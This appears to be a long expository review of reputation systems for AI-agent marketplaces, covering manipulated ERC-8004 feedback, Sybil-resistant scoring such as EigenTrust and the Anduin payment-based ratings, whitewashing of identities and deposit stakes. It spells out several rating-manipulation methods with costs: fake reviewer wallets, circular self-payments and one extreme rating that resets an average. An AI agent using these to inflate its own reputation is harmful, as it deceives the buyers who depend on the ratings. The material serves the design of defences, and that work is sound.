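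An empty registration isn't necessarily deceptive, since the owner may be reserving an identity for later. However, owners who don't add a file within a day rarely add one afterwards. Platforms also register agents in bulk for their users. One account associated with Nookplot, an agent platform, received 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them to different addresses. Registration counts are therefore a poor measure of how many agents are offering services. Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026) also set out to measure the gap between registered and active agents in *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy*.

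### What the ratings measure

On Base, 764 feedback values were above 100, and 730 of those were revenue figures. Averaging an agent's revenue with its quality rating produces a meaningless number because the two measure different things.

Selecting a single tag doesn't always help. Among 19 Ethereum records tagged "review", the middle half of the values ran from 4 to 86, apparently because some reviewers used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point scale. All 2,946 Base records tagged "trade" had the value zero.

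Agents' scores on one network also do not predict their scores on another. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with feedback on both BNB Smart Chain and Base. Nearly all scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, while their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was close to zero. Different reviewers using different scales could produce this result even if every rating were honest.

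### Evidence that a purchase took place

Feedback files can include a payment proof or a link to a specific task. Over 98% of feedback records on each network had neither.

Reviewers might have paid without attaching proof, so the researchers checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever sent anyone a signed USDC payment of the kind x402 uses. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback.

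That is strong evidence that few reviews follow an x402 purchase from the reviewer's own wallet, but weaker evidence that the reviews are fake. A customer may have paid by card or from another wallet, and a service that tests whether agents respond doesn't have to buy anything. A commenter on *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* makes a similar point, that blockchain feedback may show only the dealings people chose to record.

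### How the researchers flagged coordinated reviewers

A new wallet usually needs coins to pay transaction fees. The researchers traced who first sent coins to each reviewer's wallet, then who first funded that sender, and so on. They grouped reviewers whose funding led back to the same source and treated each group as a possible coordinated campaign. They also merged groups from different networks if the same address had funded reviewers in each.

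| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41% | 96% | 93% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The percentage for BNB Smart Chain represents only about 45 reviewers. One funder there funded 20 wallets that wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70. On Ethereum, nine wallets that shared a funder wrote 90 ratings of three agents, and 89% of those ratings were 100.

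The clearest case was on Base, where one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and all but one of the wallets then stopped making transactions. These were probably not 80 independent customers. But the flagging rule excludes wallets funded by smart contracts, so on its own it would have missed this group.

Among agents that also had other reviews, flagged reviews raised the median score on Ethereum by 7 or 11 points, depending on which of the paper's two calculations is used. They lowered it by about 10 points on BNB Smart Chain, and on Base by 9 points in one calculation and 0.2 in the other. Many of the tags on Base concern risk, so some of the flagged wallets may belong to automated rating services, which could be coordinated without trying to deceive anyone.

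### Does a shared funder mean a shared owner?

If the owners of B and C both buy their first coins from the same exchange, and it sends the coins from one of its ordinary wallets, the rule puts B and C in the same group even if their owners don't know each other. The same could happen if a platform gave each new user a small starting balance.

Excluding smart contracts doesn't solve this, because exchanges often pay out from ordinary wallets, and the researchers did not remove those. Tracing funds back through several wallets increases the risk, since the trail is more likely to reach an exchange.

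The paper's robustness checks don't settle who controls the reviewers. The paper reruns its classification of agents' descriptions with different settings, which has no bearing on that question. It also examines detailed behaviour, but reports it for only one group per network. A better check would be to apply the funding rule to randomly chosen wallets on the same networks. If the rule also linked most of those, the high percentages would be weak evidence about reviewers.

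The payment proofs give another reason for caution. On Base, 770 feedback records included a declared proof, and 713 of them came from flagged reviewers. Of the 770, 668 pointed to actual payments into the escrow contract of the Agent Commerce Protocol, a system for hiring agents. So at least 611 records from flagged reviewers pointed to actual payments. Xiong and colleagues stress that anyone can enter any proof, and some reviewers may have copied other people's payment details or paid themselves. But others may be real customers whom the rule flagged by mistake.

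The 90.6% figure is therefore best read as the share of Base reviewers with a traceable funding link, not the share who are fake. The groups with repetitive behaviour are much better evidence of coordination, and they wrote a large part of the feedback on BNB Smart Chain.

The researchers sent their findings to the Ethereum team behind the standard and revised the paper after hearing back. The paper doesn't quote the team's response or identify the changes that resulted.

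### The price of changing a score

The summary function uses a simple average and accepts numbers as large as 10³⁸, positive or negative. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, an attacker can move the average to any target τ with a single rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm.

For example, if A has ten ratings that average 90, a single rating of −900 lowers its average to zero. The agent with the most ratings in the study had 1,552, with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have lowered that average to zero.

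The researchers also estimated the cost of a less extreme attack, raising an agent's average rating past 90, which they treated as the threshold for trust. The median agent needed only one rating at the top of the scale. The median transaction fee for that rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base.

These attacks work only if the reader counts the attacker's rating. A reader that averages ratings from ten reviewers it already trusts is safe from both, unless one of the ten is dishonest.

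For comparison, the researchers added up the x402 payments they could trace to individual agents on Base. The median agent with any such payments had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of the attack. That ratio is large because the fee is tiny. A typical agent still has little money at stake, though the total excludes payments through escrow.

### Proposed repairs

The researchers recommend several changes. The right-hand column gives a remaining weakness of each.

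| Change | Remaining weakness |
| --- | --- |
| Use one standard test for working agents and hide the rest from searches | A working agent can still cheat |
| Give each tag a fixed unit and range, and define one overall rating | Reviewers can still lie |
| Replace the average with a median or similar measure, and limit each reviewer's influence | An attacker can use more wallets |
| Require a payment or a validated task behind each rating | An attacker can pay itself |
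| Make influence cost more, through deposits or weights based on payments | Honest reviewers face the cost too |
| Limit the combined influence of reviewers with a common funder | Honest customers of one exchange lose influence |

Some developers have already made similar changes. One version of the registry limits ratings to a range of 0 to 100, and a service called Helixa ignores the raw average and calculates its own score. Each change protects only the people who use that version or service.

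A median would limit the damage from a single extreme rating, but an attacker could still control it cheaply. If an agent has ten honest ratings, eleven fake ones are enough, and they would cost about three cents in fees on Base.

Requiring payment would help more, but how much depends on how payment is checked. Xiong and colleagues suggest checking that the reviewer paid the rated agent's registered wallet. With the Agent Commerce Protocol, however, customers pay into a shared escrow contract, which then pays the seller at a different address. The proposed check would therefore reject nearly all the payment proofs the researchers traced on Base, unless the registry could also trace payments through escrow.

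They also advise against combining scores across networks until each network's records are more reliable, because attackers could build a reputation on the cheapest network and use it everywhere. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes linking an agent's identities across networks and keeping a record of its penalties even if the owner later removes a link. This would make it harder to leave a bad record behind, but only for identities the owner chose to link.

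### The case for raw signals

Defenders of ERC-8004 say it was meant to supply raw records, not a trustworthy score. RNWY, a company that builds on the standard, cites De Rossi's argument that the registry gives everyone the same data. Singh adds that contributors to the early discussion feared a single official score would encourage monopoly and manipulation. With raw records, readers can choose which feedback to count, such as only that from paying customers or only that from established testing services.

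Openness has advantages. Anyone can look for the groups of wallets that the researchers found, which outsiders can't do with a private platform's reviews. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* also suggests that a catalogue can let its logged-in users rate agents and publish the results. A reader who trusts the catalogue to keep out fake accounts can then count only that catalogue's ratings.

But that reader relies on the catalogue as an intermediary. The open record also reduces privacy. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* warns that it permanently shows who rated whom, and that competitors could use this to work out which services a business relies on.

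Filtering also can't make up for a lack of honest reviews. If B counts only ratings with a payment proof, it discards more than 99% of the feedback on Base and still has to check the rest. Counting only reviewers B knows may leave none who have dealt with A. Maximum-flow filters could extend B's trust to reviewers it doesn't know, but they still need some honest reviewers to start from.

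## Computing scores that fake identities cannot cheaply raise

A buyer that knows ten honest reviewers can average their ratings and ignore everyone else's, but if it knows none of a seller's reviewers, it needs a formula that gives little weight to identities the seller may have invented.

### Averages and counts

Suppose agent X sells bad translations, and its ten real customers rate it 30 out of 100 on average. X's owner opens 90 more wallets. Each one buys a one-cent translation from X and rates it 100, and X sends the cent on to the next wallet. X's average becomes

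(10 × 30 + 90 × 100) / 100 = 93.

A real payment backs every rating, but the money stays with the same owner. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) puts the average fee for an x402 payment at 1.7 cents, so 90 purchases and 90 return payments cost about $3 in fees.

Counting payments or adding up their value fails in the same way. If a wallet pays X $100 and X sends it back, and they repeat this a hundred times, X's turnover grows by $10,000 for $3.40 in fees.

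A charge for each identity has to be large to prevent this. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) gives an example in which participants share a reward of 10 in proportion to the number of identities each has. If the others have three identities in total and each identity costs 0.1, a participant earns 10/4 − 0.1 = 2.4 with one identity and 3.8 with two. Its best choice is 14 identities, which earn about 6.8. To make one identity the best choice, the charge would have to be at least 1.5, more than half of the 2.5 that an honest participant receives before the charge.

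### EigenTrust

A better formula gives more weight to raters who are themselves well rated. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, presents a three-step formula of this kind, designed for file-sharing networks where malicious users passed off corrupt files as genuine.

First, each agent i gives each agent j a local score, sᵢⱼ, equal to the number of good jobs j has done for it minus the number of bad ones. Next, the algorithm replaces negative scores with zero and divides by the total, so that each agent has exactly one unit of trust to give:

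cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σⱼ max(sᵢⱼ, 0).

Without this normalisation, an attacker could give an accomplice a local score of a million. The table works through an example with three agents.

| Rater | Experience | Local scores | Normalised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | B: 8 good, 2 bad; C: 2 good | B 6, C 2 | B 0.75, C 0.25 |
| B | A: 5 good, 1 bad; C: 4 good | A 4, C 4 | A 0.5, C 0.5 |
| C | A: 3 good; B: 1 good, 4 bad | A 3, B −3 | A 1, B 0 |

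Finally, the algorithm gives every agent an equal share of trust, then repeatedly passes each agent's share to the agents it trusts. In the first round, A receives half of B's third and all of C's third, for a total of 50%.

| Round | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 43.8% | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| Limit | 42.1% | 31.6% | 26.3% |

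In matrix terms, each round multiplies the vector of scores by the transpose of the matrix of cᵢⱼ. The scores converge to that matrix's principal left eigenvector, which gives the algorithm its name. These scores are global, so every reader sees the same ones. Normalising the scores loses some information. C had four bad jobs from B, but its normalised score for B is zero, the same as if they had never worked together.

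### What the pre-trusted agents are for

Now suppose an owner adds two fake identities, X and Y, that rate only each other and have never dealt with an honest agent. Each of the five agents starts with 20% of all trust. X and Y pass their trust only to each other, so each keeps 20%, while A ends with 25%, B with 19% and C with 16%. Both fake identities therefore outrank B and C. If the owner had added 97 identities instead of two, they would hold 97% of all trust.

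Kamvar and colleagues' remedy is to choose a few agents in advance that everyone trusts to some extent. If p is the distribution of trust over these pre-trusted agents, each round becomes

new scores = (1 − a) × (trust passed on by other agents) + a × p,

where a is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose A is the only pre-trusted agent, a = 0.2, and all trust starts with A. X and Y then get nothing, because nobody passes them any.

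The pre-trusted agents also limit the damage when an honest agent makes a mistake. Suppose X does two good jobs for B, and B then gives X 20% of its trust. Without pre-trusted agents, X and Y would end up with all the trust, since trust flows to them and never leaves. With A pre-trusted, they end up with 19% between them.

Even so, adding Y benefits X's owner. If X had no accomplice and had rated nobody, EigenTrust would send X's trust back to A, and X's score would be 4.6%. Adding Y raises X's own score to 10.8%.

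Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in simulated networks with 63 good peers, three of them pre-trusted. When 40% of all peers were malicious and rated one another highly, about 87% of downloads were bad without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Much of that 10% came from good peers' own mistakes.

Attackers did better when they divided the work. Some malicious peers supplied only good files, earned trust and passed it to accomplices that supplied only bad ones. This achieved 5,000 bad downloads for about 400 good uploads, compared with more than 1,000 good uploads when every malicious peer mixed good and bad files.

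The algorithm also depends on whoever chooses the pre-trusted peers, because a single dishonest peer among them would compromise the scores. Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers.

### Why attackers can copy a good reputation

Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that some such starting point is unavoidable. Their result concerns symmetric scores, which depend only on an agent's place in the web of ratings, so renaming the participants changes only the names attached to the scores.

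They defined two kinds of resistance to Sybil identities. A score is value-Sybilproof if an attacker can't create extra identities to give any of its identities a higher score than it had alone. It is rank-Sybilproof if the attacker can't use them to catch up with an agent that used to rank above it. According to Loiseau's summary of the theorem in *Network Economics* (2016), no symmetric score is rank-Sybilproof, even against attackers that add only one identity, except a trivial score that ranks everyone equally.

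An attacker can cheat a symmetric score by copying the whole network. Suppose X ranks below A. X's owner creates a fake counterpart for every participant and copies every rating, so that fake B rates fake A exactly as B rates A. The record now has two halves that differ only in their names, so a symmetric score must give A and fake A the same result. X's owner then controls an identity that ranks as high as A.

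The argument holds however sophisticated the formula is. Without pre-trusted agents, EigenTrust would give A and its copy 21% each in the three-agent example. To distinguish them, a formula must give at least one agent special status independently of the ratings. EigenTrust gives this status to its pre-trusted agents, but a formula could instead give it to the agent requesting the score.

### Scores from one agent's viewpoint

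A personalised score measures how far one particular agent should trust another. If B asks about fake A, the score depends on a chain of ratings leading from B to fake A. No such chain exists because no honest agent has rated anyone in the copied half, so fake A scores zero. The real A scores well because B has dealt with it.

Maximum flow is a personalised score of this kind. It is value-Sybilproof because extra identities don't enlarge the cut, which is also why it limits losses in a credit network.

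Max-flow scoring is not rank-Sybilproof, because an attacker can rise in rank by using a fake identity to lower another agent's score. Suppose B trusts X for 5 and A for 1, and X trusts A for 5. From B's viewpoint, A's score is 6 and X's is 5. If X's owner moves X's rating of A to a second identity that nobody trusts, A's score falls to 1 and X ranks first. According to Loiseau's notes, an alternative called PathRank resists attempts to use fake identities to raise either an agent's score or its rank. It ranks agents by their single best path, so if A's best path runs through X, A already ranks no higher than X.

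Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that an attacker can profit even if none of its identities scores higher than it did alone. If X has a score of 10 and creates a hundred identities that each score 10, each can ask for work. Unlike a credit line, a score is not used up unless the system's rules make it so.

Personalised scores generally seem harder to manipulate. Lui, Parkes and Seuken (2016), in *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils*, found a personalised version of one algorithm significantly more robust than the global version. But personalised scores differ from buyer to buyer, so a marketplace can't publish a single score for each seller, and an agent without a history has no viewpoint from which to compute them.

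Other defences use the structure of the whole network. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) reviews several that start from honest agents and follow short random chains of links. These methods assume that honest participants are well connected to one another and have few links to fake ones. Attackers can defeat some of them at the edge of the network, where honest participants also have few links.

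### Taking another agent's word about work

Obligation ledgers raise a related problem when agents report their own exchanges. Suppose B decides whom to help by counting how much work each agent has done. C has never worked for B, but A reports that C worked for A. If B ignores such reports, C gets no credit for work it did for others, but if B accepts them, A can invent agents and report that they have worked.

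Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, worked out when B can have it both ways. In their model, exchanges are private, nobody can tie a report to the work itself, and B helps whichever of the agents asking for work has the highest score. They consider these conditions on the scores:

- **Independence of disconnected agents.** Removing an agent that has neither done nor received any work changes nobody else's score.
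- **Anonymity.** Renaming agents other than B changes no scores except by moving them to the new names.
- **Long-term misreport-proofness.** If later events are the same either way, an agent asking for work can't raise its own score, or lower that of another agent asking for work, by making a false report.
- **Strong transitive trust.** Whatever the existing record, there is some agent A and some amounts of work for which the following holds. If A does its amount for B, any number of newcomers each do their amount for A, and A reports this truthfully, B will do one unit of work for each newcomer in turn.
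- **Weak transitive trust.** The same holds for a single newcomer.

They also distinguish two degrees of harm. A Sybil attack is weakly beneficial if the attacker or one of its fake identities gets a unit of work that would otherwise have gone to someone else, and a fake identity's gain doesn't lower the attacker's own score. It is strongly beneficial if the attacker can repeat the process to increase the ratio of work received to work done without limit.

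Seuken and Parkes prove that any scoring rule that meets the first four conditions is open to strongly beneficial attacks. Suppose A does the required work for B and could refer a thousand honest newcomers. Instead, it creates a thousand fake identities and reports that each has worked for it. Anonymity requires B to treat them as it would have treated the honest newcomers, and misreport-proofness prevents B from holding the false reports against A. The fake identities therefore receive a thousand units of work, although A has done no more than it would have for one.

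With weak transitive trust, a rule can prevent strongly beneficial attacks but not weakly beneficial ones. The table compares four rules. Drop-Edge ignores reports from agents that are asking for work at the time. It scores each agent by the maximum flow of work from that agent to B, minus the flow in the other direction.

| Rule | Honest reports never hurt the reporter | Referrals | Attacks that still work |
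| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop-Edge | Yes | Unlimited | Strongly beneficial |
| Drop-Edge with a limit on each agent's referrals | Yes | Limited | Weakly beneficial |
| Drop-Edge that charges the referrer | No | Limited | None |
| The same score for everyone | Yes | None | None |

Suppose A has done 10 units of work for B. Under the second rule, agents that A refers can use up those 10 units, after which B ignores A's referrals. But A can still claim 10 units for itself, so if the agents it refers are its own fake identities, it could get 20 units of work in return for 10.

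Under the third rule, each unit of work that B does for a referred agent is also subtracted from A's score. This makes fake identities pointless, but it also gives A a reason not to mention C's honest work. Seuken and Parkes explain that credit networks resist Sybil identities in a similar way, because an agent that vouches for another is liable for what the other consumes.

Stannat and colleagues found a flaw in a 2011 proof, and Seuken and Parkes agreed. The proof compared a finite gain with zero work. The 2014 theorem avoids this by requiring unlimited referrals, which lets the attacker's gain grow with the number of fake identities.

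### Anduin: ratings from payments

The theorem assumes that reports are free to make, but an attacker can't record a blockchain payment to an honest seller without making it. Anduin, which researchers at Circle published in November 2026, uses this to rate x402 sellers without reviews. Circle issues USDC, so it has a commercial interest in this market.

Suppose B wants a new seller.

1. Anduin lists the sellers that B has paid in the past 90 days. Here, that is only A.
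2. It finds other buyers that have paid A. These are D and F.
3. It lists the sellers that D or F has paid and B hasn't. Here, that is E.
4. It rates E by the payments along the routes B–A–D–E and B–A–F–E.

In the paper's example, B has paid A $4, D has paid A and E $8 each, and F has paid A and E $1 each. Ramji and colleagues propose three ways to turn these payments into a rating.

The first is the maximum flow from B to E. Both routes start with B's $4, so the rating is 4. The rating can never exceed what B has spent with its known sellers, which causes many ties.

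The second lets each fellow buyer draw on B's $4 separately. If w(b, p) is what buyer b has paid seller p, the rating of seller e from buyer b's viewpoint is

Σ_d min( Σ_p min(w(b, p), w(d, p)), w(d, e) ),

where p runs over b's known sellers and d over the other buyers that have paid them. D contributes 4 and F contributes 1, so E's rating is 5.

The third algorithm pools the separate allowances. Two fellow buyers have paid both A and E, so it doubles B's $4 to $8 and then computes the maximum flow. D's payments are large enough to carry all $8, so E's rating is 8.

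Post and colleagues had already used maximum flow in Bazaar, but only to decide whether one purchase looked safe. Anduin has to rank hundreds of sellers, and the second and third versions are mainly for breaking ties.

### Accuracy and the price of an attack

The researchers collected 66.1 million x402 payments worth $6.1 million, made over 157 days on 16 blockchains. They computed ratings from the 90 days to 21 June 2026 and tested them against purchases in the next 30 days. Of 136,646 buyers, only 3,656 bought anything in those 30 days, and 813 of those bought from an established seller (one that at least two buyers had paid) that they had never paid before. A rating was accurate if its top-ranked seller, out of 381 on average, was the one the buyer chose.

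The researchers then added a seller controlled by an attacker and calculated the least the attacker would have to spend to reach a given position in the ranking. The table compares Anduin with three simpler rankings. Collaborative filtering, a standard method for recommending products, counts how many fellow buyers have paid a seller.

| Ranking | Accuracy | First place for all 813 buyers | Top ten for all 813 | First place for the largest buyer |
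| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of payments | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 | – |
| Fellow buyers' spending | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 | – |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $100 | $1.86 |
| Anduin, maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $1,701 | $289 |
| Anduin, separate | 20.0% | $4,330 | $961 | $289 |
| Anduin, pooled | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 | $291 |

The pooled version is about as accurate as collaborative filtering, with a gap of 0.4 percentage points, or about three of 813 buyers, but it costs 23 times as much to manipulate. The paper's headline accuracy of 23.6% and its attack costs were calculated with different payment weightings, so 22.8% is the fairer accuracy figure to compare with the attack cost of $8,259.

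The advantage is smaller for buyers that look further down the list. Reaching the top ten costs about 11 times as much as under collaborative filtering. Ranking by number of payments appears to protect first place very well, but only because one seller had received millions of payments.

The total also doesn't show how cheap it is to reach first place on some individual buyers' lists. The largest buyer had spent $12,612 in 90 days, or about $140 a day, and first place on its list cost $291. A seller would recover that cost in just over two days if it captured all of the buyer's spending, or in about three weeks if it captured a tenth.

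### What the guarantee covers

Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker who pays m dollars to other people's sellers can't give its own seller a rating above m, however many identities it creates. Every route from B to the attacker's seller passes through a buyer that paid one of B's known sellers. If that buyer is fake, the attacker made that payment with real money.

The proof assumes that no honest fellow buyer has ever paid the attacker's seller, so it doesn't cover a seller that serves D, an honest buyer, well for a month. D's payments raise the seller's rating with B, and the attacker earns money instead of spending it and can then start cheating.

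D's payments would count even if the work had been bad from the start, so a cheated customer raises the cheat's rating as much as a satisfied one does. Repeat purchases are some evidence of satisfaction, but 51% of buyer–seller pairs had only one payment between them. Weighting each pair by the number of different days on which they traded may help, since cheated buyers seldom come back. This weighting also raised the pooled version's accuracy to 25.5%. The researchers left it out of their main cost estimates because they couldn't estimate what waiting would cost an attacker.

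The proof also assumes that the attacker owns none of B's known sellers. Suppose B once paid X $4, and X's owner wants to promote a second seller, Z. A hundred fake buyers each pay $4 to X and $4 to Z, and the owner keeps all the money. Z's rating reaches 400 under the separate and pooled versions for less than $10 in fees. Under plain maximum flow it stops at 4, because B has spent only $4 with X. Plain maximum flow therefore resists this attack best, although it ranks sellers worst. The attack needs a fairly large first sale. If B had paid X one cent, each fake buyer would add less to Z's rating than it cost in fees.

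Even when the guarantee holds, the attacker may lose less than m, because it may be able to use or resell what it buys. The limit also applies to each seller separately. Once the fake buyers have paid B's known sellers, they can pay ten of the attacker's sellers as easily as one, so filling the top ten costs little more than taking first place.

### Predicting a purchase is not judging quality

Anduin's accuracy measures how well it predicts the next seller a buyer will choose. Predicting a popular seller with poor translations counts as correct if the buyer chooses it. The test does not measure whether any of the 813 buyers was pleased with its purchase.

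Some of the buyers may not have been independent either. The researchers removed payments from a wallet to itself, but Ling and colleagues had found that most x402 payments on Base stayed within groups of wallets that seemed linked. If one owner runs fifty wallets that all buy the same services, it is easy to predict what one wallet will buy from the purchases of the other 49. That would raise the measured accuracy of Anduin and of collaborative filtering without showing that either can find a good seller for an unrelated buyer.

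The 813 are also only 0.6% of the buyers in the data. Most of the rest made no purchases in the following month, so the test can't show how useful the ratings would have been to them.

### Newcomers without a rating

A buyer that has never paid anyone has no known sellers, so Anduin can't rate any seller for it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start with a curated list, which requires them to trust whoever compiles it. After one purchase, a buyer has only a narrow viewpoint.

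New sellers are worse off because they can't fix the problem themselves. A seller stays off B's list until one of B's fellow buyers pays it, and the test also left out sellers with only one customer. If buyers choose only rated sellers, a good new translator may never get its first job.

EigenTrust gives newcomers a chance to build a reputation by reserving a 10% chance of selection for peers with a score of zero. But fake identities also have a score of zero, so if there are 20 honest newcomers and 980 fake ones, the honest ones share 2% of that 10%, or 0.2% of all jobs. The attacker can cheat once with each identity and then discard it. Kamvar and colleagues recommend making each new user solve a puzzle that computers can't. A market for AI agents can't use such a test because its honest members would fail it too.

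Buyers could instead test unknown sellers with very small jobs. With the same 20 honest newcomers among 1,000, a buyer choosing at random would need about 48 attempts on average to find an honest one. At a cent each, that is 48 cents plus the cost of checking the work. This could be worthwhile for a buyer that plans to order thousands of translations, and its later payments would make the seller visible to other buyers. A buyer that needs only one translation would do better to wait until another buyer has paid for the search.

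## Abandoned identities, deposits and accountable owners

Buyers have reason to be wary of a seller with no history, because it may be an old seller with a new name. When identities are easy to create, an owner can inflate a good record with fake reviewers, or escape a bad one by starting again under a new name, which is called whitewashing. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how whitewashing harms everyone else.

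### Why honest newcomers pay

In their model, players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. A public record shows what every name has done. Each period, some players leave for good and the same number of newcomers arrive.

Players can keep cooperating by punishing only those who broke the rules in the previous period, as long as nobody can change names. If new names are free, a player can cheat, gain an extra payoff of 1 and return unpunished as a newcomer.

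One way to prevent this is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Newcomers cooperate, but established players sometimes cheat them, so anyone who abandons a name has to go through this again. If 10% of players leave in each period, the model's formula requires established players to cheat newcomers in about 58% of periods, which cuts a newcomer's expected earnings in its first period from 1 to roughly zero. Established players keep part of what newcomers lose, so the overall loss is only about 5% of the gains from full cooperation.

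Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does much better than one that puts newcomers at a disadvantage. A cheat who starts again under a new identity has to lose at least as much as cheating gains, and genuine newcomers have to bear the same loss because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats. If players never made mistakes, they could welcome newcomers and agree to stop cooperating forever if anyone cheated, but in practice a single mistake would then end all cooperation.

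Dues can take the form of lower prices or greater risk. In online trading of cards for the game Magic, a trader without a reputation had to send a card first and risk getting nothing back. A new translation agent could offer discounts or start with very small jobs. In Friedman and Resnick's analysis, discounts are better because established players gain what the newcomer gives up, while starting small holds back trade that would have benefited both sides.

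### Entry fees and names that people can get only once

A market can instead charge for each new name. A fee transfers money rather than wasting it, and buyers can then trust newcomers from the start. But one fee rarely suits everyone. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which losing money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. With the example's payoffs and 10% turnover, a fee must be about 111 to deter the rich from cheating and returning under a new name, but a poor player can expect to gain only 10 before leaving. Poor players would stay out of a market with that fee, and a fee they could afford would not deter the rich.

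Their other remedy is a name that each person can get only once in each market. An issuer checks who the applicant is but never learns which name the applicant uses. Encryption makes this possible, but Friedman and Resnick explain it with carbon paper:

1. B's owner writes a new name on a letter and seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper.
2. The owner signs the outside with their real name and sends the envelope to the issuer.
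3. The issuer checks that this person has not applied before, then signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter.
4. The owner takes out the letter and uses it in the market as proof that the name is their only one.

People can still trade under ordinary names, but others will refuse to cooperate with anyone who does, so a cheat gains nothing by returning under a new one. In the model, this restores nearly full cooperation without penalising newcomers.

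The drawback is that everyone has to trust the issuer to give each person only one name. Competing issuers would have to share lists of applicants, so Friedman and Resnick expect a monopoly and suggest auctioning the right to run it. An issuer could also guess who owns a name by noting when it first appears in the market, unless owners wait a random time before using it. A cheat can also get more names by persuading other people to apply for them.

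### What an agent loses by changing its name

Suppose A earns 2 per period and has a discount factor of 0.9. If it keeps its name, its present and future earnings are worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. If it changes its name, it earns nothing for ten periods while it builds a new reputation, so its earnings are worth 0.9¹⁰ × 20, or about 7. A therefore loses about 13 by abandoning its old name.

A client now gives A a job handling money, and A could steal 30. If A stole the money and started again under a new name, it would end up 17 ahead. A stake is a deposit that A forfeits if it is found to have misbehaved, and a stake of about 17 would remove the temptation. The table shows how the stake needed depends on how long a new name goes without work.

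| Periods without work | Cost of abandoning the old name | Stake needed to deter a theft of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 5 | 8 | 22 |
| 10 | 13 | 17 |
| 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Forever | 20 | 10 |

Without a stake, even permanent exclusion would not protect this client. Longer waits also hurt honest newcomers, whose prospects fall from 20 with no wait to about 7 with a ten-period wait and 2 with a twenty-period wait.

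### When a better reputation makes cheating more tempting

In the example, the amount A can steal does not depend on its reputation. In a real market, clients give more work and money to agents they trust, so an agent might serve well for months to attract a job worth stealing from, much as a borrower might repay small loans before defaulting on a large one. Gatta and colleagues model this by letting an agent's business grow with its reputation.

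An agent's reputation has two parts, each between 0 and 1. Its level, F, measures how good its ratings are, and its maturity, M, measures how much evidence supports them. Demand rises with both. In the paper's numerical examples, an agent's business is √(F × M), so an agent with F = 0.9 handles 0.19 units of business when M = 0.04 and 0.9 units when M = 0.9.

In each period, the agent chooses between two actions:

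- **Serve.** It earns a fee, f, on each unit of business and decides how much effort to make. More effort costs more but improves future ratings.
- **Cheat.** It steals a share, θ, of the business it is handling, pays a fixed cost to re-enter the market and starts again with almost no reputation.

A better reputation raises the payoff from both actions, because the agent has more future fees to lose but also more to steal now. When reputations change very slowly, the comparison is simple. Each extra unit of business brings θ to a cheat once, while an honest agent earns f on it in every period. A better reputation therefore makes cheating more tempting if

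θ > f / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor.

The paper's baseline has θ = 0.7 and f = 0.06. If γ = 0.95, the right-hand side is 1.2, so a better reputation strengthens the incentive to be honest. If γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.6, and a better reputation increases the temptation to cheat. The model's formulas then imply that an agent cheats once its business exceeds about 45% of the maximum. Of the two agents with F = 0.9, the one with the thin record would serve and the one with the long record would cheat, so a buyer who relied on the longer record would choose the wrong agent.

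Gatta and colleagues also compare making a cheating agent start again with letting it keep its name and much of its reputation, though its ratings fall. Their simulations generally find that cheating benefits the agent in more situations when it keeps its name. A registry that averages one theft with a thousand good ratings may therefore deter cheating less than a market that refuses to deal with the name again, even if the owner can open a new one.

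These results come from a model with illustrative parameters, so they show what can happen but not how often. The simple condition above also becomes less reliable as reputations change faster. It matches the full simulation closely when each period changes a reputation by 0.1% of the gap between old and new evidence, but noticeably less well at 10% or 20%.

### What a stake costs

In the same model, a stake is a fixed share of the business an agent handles. At the baseline values of γ = 0.9 and a capital cost of 3% per period, the formulas imply that a stake of about 8% is enough to stop all cheating when reputations change slowly.

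Stakes also make honest work less profitable, because the agent could have used the money elsewhere. In the earlier example, A needed a stake of 17. If tying up capital costs 1% per period, the necessary stake rises only to 18 and costs A 0.18 per period. At 5%, it rises to 25 and costs 1.26 per period, well over half of A's earnings. The stake has to be larger because A earns less by staying honest, so its name is worth less to it. Above about 6.7%, no stake can deter the theft and still leave A with a profit.

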